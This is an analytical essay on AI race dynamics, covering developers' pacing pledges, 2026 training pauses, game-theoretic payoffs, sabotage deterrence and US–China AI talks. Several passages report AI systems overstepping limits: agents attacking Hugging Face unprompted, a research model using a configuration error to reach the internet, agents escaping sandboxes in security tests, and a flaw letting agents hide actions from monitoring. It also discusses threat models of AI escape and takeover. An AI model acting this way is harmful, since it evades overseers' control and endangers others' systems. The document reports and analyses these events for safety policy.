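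Employees can add to the pressure. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at the leading companies signed a statement urging the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signers, who didn't ask for a pause, wanted companies to have the option of slowing down later, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them (Fortune, 2026).

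Companies also compete for researchers, and some researchers care about safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. He calls the general strategy a "race to the top". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead its competitors about what matters to recruits.

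Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to get others to raise their standards, but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the added influence doesn't justify the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate and thinks a company in second place can also set an example.

### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains perhaps the strongest promise any developer has made about a race to AGI. OpenAI feared that a race would leave no time for safety, so it committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

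A promise like this would help the leader as much as a very long lead. In the earlier example, the leader could choose a safety level of only 0.4, but it could choose complete safety if it were certain that the follower would stop. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values, is careful enough and is close to success. It isn't known to have invoked the clause, although Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all said that very powerful AI may be only a few years away.

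The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but Altman (2026) did not repeat its promise in *Our principles*, which set out the company's approach that April. He wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. This is broader in one respect, because it could apply while OpenAI was ahead. But it has no trigger, and working with a competitor is a much smaller concession than giving way to one. Altman also said that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why its principles changed, but he did not mention the charter's promise.

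In July 2023 OpenAI also promised to devote, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible in 2024, and *Against racing to AGI* cites a Fortune report that the company had broken the promise.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised share of its computing power would have shrunk every year, because it was a fifth of the chips OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's computing power doubled annually, that fifth would be 10 percent of the total after one year and little more than 1 percent after four. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a minimum share for safety that applies to all of a company's computing power, with auditors inside the company to check it. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, the company would have to publish nearly all the code and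 results produced with that share. The government would raise or lower the minimum as it measured how capable AI had become.

### Anthropic's condition

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise from its safety policy and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

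The new condition follows the logic of the racing model, but it also makes the commitment weakest when the race is closest. The median lead between companies is about seven weeks, so the condition might rarely apply, and Anthropic would decide whether it did.

In June Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. The leading developers would all have to take part, and each would need a credible way to show that it had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*) that he didn't consider this a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

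### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei's position changed in September, when he asked the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. He did so because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as it was helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

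He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them.
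2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the first of the three steps. Under the other two, companies would slow down together, which would reduce the American lead over China unless China slowed down as well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to protect that lead through restrictions on chips and measures against theft and distillation.

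Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would do little about the danger Amodei described, which comes largely from systems that companies use internally. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither man fully endorsed the plan, and that both Anthropic and xAI were raising money to build more capable systems.

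Governments were less welcoming. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the blogger Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Later in September, however, the White House and several AI companies signed a voluntary accord recommending steps similar to Amodei's first, and the United States and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

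By December, evaluators had begun work. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI has granted the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

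### What the companies stopped in 2026

In August, after the incidents, OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, by the companies' own accounts. The table shows three other occasions when a company held something back.

| Company and date | What it held back | For how long | What continued or resumed |
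|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from February | General release of Claude Mythos | About four months | Selected partners used the model to fix software bugs |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Smaller research projects and releases of some other models |

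OpenAI paused training because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Before resuming, the company set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents escaped and reached the live internet during these tests. The pause was therefore mainly for security repairs and left little time for alignment research.

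Anthropic's delay is closer to a leader choosing to spend its lead on safety. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company wanted time to protect its model weights better and improve its alignment work, and was not responding to a security incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving over 100 more. The company would wait longer if its safeguards weren't ready in January.

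Six weeks is most of the median lead between companies, but pausing for that long would reduce the risk by a limited amount. On Gan's assumptions, a six-week pause at the start of the takeoff would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 63 percent, and only if the company put all its computing power into safety, whereas Anthropic continued other research.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay either, since only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to start. *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this point and notes that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Its blogger accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. The company's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

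Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos. But a company can keep developing its next system while it withholds the last one, so a late release loses it customers and revenue without necessarily slowing its research.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it can use the model for safety research but not for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

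The philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost laughable. He compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when he should stop the car. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate us from dangerous superintelligence. In that case, the 14-day waits under Anthropic's voluntary rule would add up to 12 weeks. The 60-to-90-day waits under Amodei's proposed law would add up to 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two he asked for in September.

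### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had to choose what to do with its nuclear monopoly, which some thought gave it a decisive advantage. Some people, including senior military officers, wanted a preventive war, but according to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. In 1950, the year after the first Soviet test, the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, Orvil Anderson, for publicly advocating such an attack.

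The Baruch Plan was the closest the United States came to giving up its nuclear monopoly for everyone's safety. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once international control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and control agreed afterwards. Either order would have left one side exposed for a time. During the talks, the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll and continued to build others. The United Nations commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

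The nuclear monopoly let the United States spend less on defence and keep fewer soldiers. It cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years, partly because the bomb offset the larger Soviet army in Europe. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though these aircraft couldn't carry atomic bombs. He didn't use the monopoly to force the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe or to stop its nuclear programme. The United States also didn't use those years to develop the locks for nuclear weapons whose basic designs it later shared with the Soviet Union.

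The Americans also overestimated how long their lead would last, though during the war they had underestimated their lead over Germany. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one the following month. A leader that had planned in 1949 to spend four more years of its lead on safety would have lost that lead the same year.

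This history is mildly reassuring about conquest, since a democracy with a great military advantage chose not to attack. It is less reassuring about safety, because the leader mostly used its advantage to save money and would give it up only on terms its rival refused.

### Keeping power instead

A leader might also use a decisive strategic advantage to make its own rule permanent. *Against racing to AGI* lists this as a separate catastrophic risk, which would remain even if developers solved alignment. Alignment could also make it worse, because dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, while an AI system that reliably obeys its operators would obey them in a coup.

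A leader with good intentions might monitor chips, inspect data centres and shut down rival projects to protect the world from careless developers, but each of these powers would also protect its own position. Even if the first holder used them well, later ones might not. If control passed to someone new every five years, and each new holder had a 2 percent chance of abusing it, the chance that at least one of the 20 holders in a century would do so is about 33 percent.

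OpenAI's charter and Altman's principles both oppose concentrating power in this way, and Altman wants democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI. Neither document gives anyone outside the company the power to enforce this. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes more formal safeguards for a single project run by the American government:

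- Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal authority to block the training of new models or the expansion of their permissions.
- Technical staff and leaders could each trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to show that it was safe before starting each new stage.
- Staff could dissent through a protected channel, with a representative to argue their case so that they could remain anonymous.
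- One team would estimate the risks, and a separate team would be responsible for reducing them.
- A geopolitics division would prepare for crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.

She also wants the project to plan from the start how it would use a decisive advantage without violence and without taking away its adversaries' sovereignty. She calls this "a very fine needle to thread" and says the project should turn to diplomacy if that proves impossible.

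These safeguards would work best before anyone had a decisive advantage. A board created by Congress could stop a project that still depended on public money and human staff, but leaders who already commanded AI systems that could overpower everyone else could ignore it. The safeguards also depend on people outside the leadership knowing what the project is doing, which is harder when the project has to keep secrets from foreign spies.

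### Ten people inside an unwilling company

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks safety researchers too often plan for a responsible developer with a large lead. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025) he imagines a company that talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously, though ten of its employees do. They have perhaps 3 percent of its computing power and little political influence, and the company tolerates them only as long as keeping them is easier than firing them.

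A small group inside an AI company could still gather evidence of danger, make it harder for an AI system to escape, and work on aligning a model they could trust with further research. Their methods would have to use few resources and create almost no work for anyone else, because their colleagues would drop any precaution that slowed their own work. Shlegeris therefore favours measures that one small team can run by itself, such as monitoring the company's own AI agents. He thinks ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially.

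Commenters on the post were less hopeful. One argued that almost every useful safety measure affects everyone else's work. He thought the team would probably get about 0.3 percent of computing power but could still do useful work with it. Another pointed out that 3 percent would probably exceed what OpenAI had promised for superalignment. The company might also keep its teams from sharing information, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or do its most important work in a small secret group.

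Shlegeris considers it quite plausible that a clear leader would be as irresponsible as this company. In that case, even a long lead would do little for safety. He suggests that more responsible companies behind it should concentrate on safety research that the leader's ten employees could use, even if that means doing somewhat less to reduce the risks from their own systems. If several companies are equally advanced and only some are careless, he thinks the employees of a careless company should concentrate on preventing disasters there, because people elsewhere can do the research.

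One commenter found it hard to imagine any company yielding to a leader it considered irresponsible, or perhaps even to a responsible one, partly because it couldn't be sure how far ahead the leader was. The commenter suggested finding ways for a company to prove its lead without revealing how it got there, so that others could make enforceable promises to yield once they had proof. OpenAI's charter has no such test, so the company can decide that no rival has come close enough for it to yield.

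## Does competing for the advantage use up the room for safety?

### The case for getting there first

If some country is going to gain a decisive strategic advantage, supporters of an AI race want it to be a careful and democratic one. They add that a country that wins by a comfortable margin can slow down before the most dangerous stage. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that the free world's survival would be at stake. In a 2024 essay, Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to gain military superiority, which he hoped would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position at the end of the Cold War. He still wanted to protect the American lead when he called for a slowdown in September 2026.

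The idea has also reached the American government. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and the government's 2025 plan for AI had "Winning the Race" in its title.

Katzke and Futerman, who oppose a race, describe how a government could reasonably decide to build superintelligence while believing that it might kill everyone. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers being at China's mercy as bad as extinction. It would then build, because that is the smaller risk.

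The example leaves out the effects of the race itself. Holding back would be safer if hurrying raised the American risk of losing control from 10 to 25 percent, or if an agreement that both countries could verify cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 to 5 percent. Much of the disagreement about racing is about how much these two numbers would change.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and governments understand this and put their own survival first. But in that case, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The attack could be limited to hacking or conventional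 missiles, in the hope that the United States wouldn't risk a nuclear war over it. In one war game about a race to very powerful AI, the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

They see three ways a country could race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals don't realise how important superintelligence is. In that case they aren't racing, and the country has no need to race either.
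- It hides the project. This is unlikely to work, because rivals can watch construction sites, energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- Its rivals think they have a good chance of winning, so they prefer competing to attacking. This requires a very close race, in which both sides put nearly everything into capability.

The third case would probably avoid war, but it would also remove the margin for safety that was supposed to justify racing. Spies create a similar problem. If rivals can steal the leader's models, its lead disappears, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

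The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly, which is some evidence that governments are slower to attack than this argument suggests. However, a Soviet bomb threatened only to end that monopoly. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to leave it defenceless would have a stronger motive to attack. Governments that doubt superintelligence is near might wait until it was too late to attack, which would help a country that was ahead in AI and wanted to pause.

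A country that avoided war would face two more dangers. A system able to overpower a rival's armed forces could also overpower those of its own country if it escaped control. And the few people who controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which they could use to end democracy even if the country had entered the race to protect it.

### Safety research in a race

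Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing would also weaken the safety research a lead is supposed to make possible. They use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which a developer has a safety range, the most capable system it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the most capable system it has built so far. Tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts and audits can show when the frontier is about to pass the safety range, but this helps only if the developer can then stop, and competition makes stopping harder. Methods that control an AI system only up to a certain level of ability have the same weakness, because somebody must keep the system below that level.

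A race also harms safety by shortening the time between generations of AI. If that time falls from eight months to four, researchers have half as long to study each generation and use it for safety work. They will know less when the next one arrives, even if they have the same number of people and AI systems.

Alignment would remove only one of the five catastrophic risks they list. The others are deliberate misuse by whoever controls the AI, a preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to AI systems. Reducing these risks depends partly on laws, treaties and public debate, which take time however good the AI is. A race also encourages secrecy, which limits public debate.

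Supporters of racing could reply that a leader should hurry only until its systems are good enough to help with safety, and then stop, much as the AI Futures Project's roadmap recommends for companies. This would avoid some of the harm. But the leader would have to be far enough ahead to stop, and if Katzke and Futerman are right, its rivals would have the most reason to attack at that point.

### How the payoffs change

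Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a game that represents the racers' view, then change its numbers three times. Two countries each decide whether to race or hold back, and higher numbers are better. The table gives the results for one country. The last column, which isn't in their paper, shows how likely the rival must be to hold back for holding back to become the better choice.

| Version of the game | Both hold back | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race | Holding back is better if the rival does so with a probability of |
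|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Never better |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Never better |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Never better |
| Cooperation is worth more | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | More than 1/3 |

The first version is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would be better off if neither raced, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does.

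In the second version, each country's payoff when both race falls from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks and the damage to safety research. This makes the outcome worse without changing either country's choice. A country still gets 4 instead of 3 by racing against a rival that holds back, and 1 instead of 0 by racing against one that also races.

The third version lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, since a country sure its rival won't race would be indifferent. But racing is never worse, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race, so a cautious government would still race.

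The argument for restraint therefore depends on the fourth version of the game, in which the value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5. The reason given for the increase is that cooperation and deterrence could reduce the risks of AI, and cooperation could also make war less likely. The higher value turns the game into a trust dilemma, where each country wants to hold back if it expects the other to. If both race, neither gains by stopping alone.

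The earlier changes still matter because they reduce how much trust a country needs. If mutual restraint were worth 5 but the other numbers stayed as the racers had them, a country would need to think its rival more than two-thirds likely to hold back. With all three changes, one-third is enough. Katzke and Futerman use a similar game in which mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, and both racing 1. A country should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They conclude that methods for checking an agreement could work even if they were far from perfect.

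These fractions shouldn't be taken literally, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean their numbers only as a ranking. The numbers also leave out the possibility that extinction is worse than domination by a rival. If a race between both countries were worth −1, holding back would be the better choice in the fourth version whatever the rival did. However, a country gets the full 5 only if the two countries actually cooperate. If they merely refrained from racing, without inspections or joint safety work, each might get closer to 3 and would then be tempted to race again.

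They also think a country that races may convince its rival that it must race too, even if the rival had no such plan. In 2025, they didn't think a race had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many strong models were open-weight. That assessment is harder to defend in late 2026, when the American president says that whoever wins AI wins, though many strong Chinese models are still open-weight.

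None of the four versions lets a country get ahead and then slow down, which is the strategy that matters most for safety. Each country chooses once between racing and restraint, so it can't do one and then the other. The games are good at showing when two countries would start a race, but they don't cover what a winner could do with its lead.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Some strategists expect rivals to prevent anyone from getting far ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a name that recalls nuclear mutual assured destruction. A country that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project, first by secret sabotage, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing its data centres, so no country would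 try. Hendrycks and his colleagues argue that threatening sabotage costs a country much less than an all-out race and is less likely to fail.

If deterrence held, every country would gain time for safety research, including those with no lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it deserves further study for this reason, particularly if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seemed close. But they raise several objections:

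- Sabotage can destroy a data centre, but it can't stop researchers from finding better methods or manufacturers from making better chips. Eventually a project might not need a large data centre at all, so deterrence would probably only delay superintelligence.
- A well-funded project could use AI to find and fix its own security flaws. If cyberattacks and sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a government might fire them at a data centre because of a mistaken report about what was inside.
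- Every important government has to know about the threat and believe it. One that thinks superintelligence is harmless, or decades away, may not understand why anyone would attack its computers.
- Countries might train their AI systems to defeat a powerful enemy, which could make the systems more likely to seek power for themselves. They would probably train AI to favour their own side in any case, so it's unclear how much difference this would make.

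The second objection seems the most serious, because the method least likely to cause war is also the one that better AI might defeat. But a race carries its own risk of war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't claim to know which risk is greater.

Deterrence would also make it harder for a leader to use its lead for safety work. A government can't easily tell from outside whether a rival's project has paused for that work or is preparing the final step to superintelligence. If a leader stopped just short of superintelligence and still faced a 5 percent chance of sabotage by rivals each month, it would have about a 74 percent chance of completing a six-month pause undisturbed.

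### Slowing down by agreement

Plan A, the ten-year delay that the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*, would instead create time for safety through a treaty. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the proposal as basically an arms-control deal that still lets alignment research advance. The United States and China would ban runaway intelligence explosions, and several companies in several countries would improve their systems slowly. No country or company would be far ahead, so nobody would have to trust a leader to use its advantage well.

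Both governments would first count their AI chips. Once they were confident they had found nearly all of them, they would move the chips to licensed data centres called whitesites, which the other side's auditors could inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten, the auditors would check monitoring equipment that showed each government what the other's data centres were doing. This equipment doesn't exist yet but might be ready within one or two years. Other auditors would work in the chip factories to make sure that all new chips went to whitesites. Each government would also keep its newest computers where the other could reach them, so a government that broke the deal would risk losing the machines it needed to benefit from cheating.

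Even with the slowdown, change would be very fast by ordinary standards. According to 80,000 Hours, only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. The treaty would therefore have to cover computers that most of the economy depended on.

This makes inspection harder. Katzke and Futerman draw on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's finding that arms-control treaties are rare mainly because inspections that would reveal cheating often reveal military secrets too. Treaties work best for technology that inspectors can easily tell apart from civilian equipment and that a country doesn't use throughout its economy. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence projects could meet both conditions, because the projects would need enormous, recognisable data centres and nobody would yet depend on the result. Plan A meets the first condition fairly well, but its whitesites would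 hold ordinary business and perhaps military computing alongside the research that the treaty limits.

The two governments might also want incompatible terms. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms, time to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. These are the terms Washington would be least willing to accept. Beijing, in turn, would see a treaty that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. If the United States insisted on a lead of at least six months and China refused to be more than three months behind, no treaty would satisfy both, however good the inspections were.

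Fear might change what each side would accept, since a government would give up more of its lead if it thought an uncontrolled AI was likely to destroy it. The AI Futures Project's scenario seems to assume that politicians will think this way by 2028, but a reader who commented on the project's announcement doubts that they will. The reader also expects that a government convinced of the danger would simply take over the AI companies, a possibility the reader found missing from the scenario.

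### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The real talks have been much more modest. Besides the hotline for AI incidents, the two countries agreed during Xi Jinping's September 2026 state visit to the United States to hold a regular dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

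Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that to set up the hotline, both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He expects that the hotline might cover an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be near the most that relations currently allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

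In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bucknall and colleagues considered tests among the riskier kinds of work to share with a rival, so such an exchange would be a meaningful step.

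Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. China's account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from Xinhua, is broader and vaguer. It says Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

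Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, because superintelligence might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details about their content or when negotiations would start. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would help China win and had told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation". Reuters expected the two leaders to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

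The talks could help prevent an AI accident from turning into a war, and contacts made now might make a larger agreement easier later. But no agreement yet limits how fast either country improves its AI, so neither country's developers have gained any time for safety work. Competition has also continued. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

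### Spending a lead that already exists

A country can have a lead without having raced for a decisive advantage, as the United States does with its seven-month lead over China. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, so their argument doesn't imply that the United States should give up its lead.

An existing lead may even make cooperation easier to start, because the leader risks less by pausing first than the country behind it does. In the last version of the payoff game, a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0, because it falls behind. A country seven months ahead could pause for two months, find out whether its rival was still racing, and resume in front. If this raised its payoff when its rival races from 0 to 0.5, a one-in-five chance that its rival would hold back would be enough to justify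 pausing, instead of one in three. If a short pause left it no worse off than racing on, any chance would be enough.

On the other hand, a leader that wants to keep its lead during a pause has to stop its rivals from catching up, and export controls and secrecy look much the same to Beijing whether their purpose is safety or domination. The leader could invite foreign inspectors to confirm that it had paused, as under Plan A, but the inspectors might learn enough to help their own country's companies.

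A seven-month lead is probably too small to frighten a nuclear-armed rival into attacking, but on Gan's assumptions, using all of it for a pause would still leave a considerable risk of catastrophe. A pause of several years would reduce the risk far more, but rivals would have strong reasons to sabotage the leader before its lead grew that long. The leads that a country can most safely use for a pause may therefore be too short to solve the problem, unless the pause also persuades others to slow down.

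Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect restraint to slow rivals at least sometimes, because a country that isn't racing gives them less reason to race. Bessent, by contrast, said after the Shenzhen meeting that American companies had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right about China, a pause would mainly help it catch up. The United States could test this with little loss of its lead by pausing for a few weeks, but China might not notice or believe such a short pause, and a longer one would use up more of the lead.
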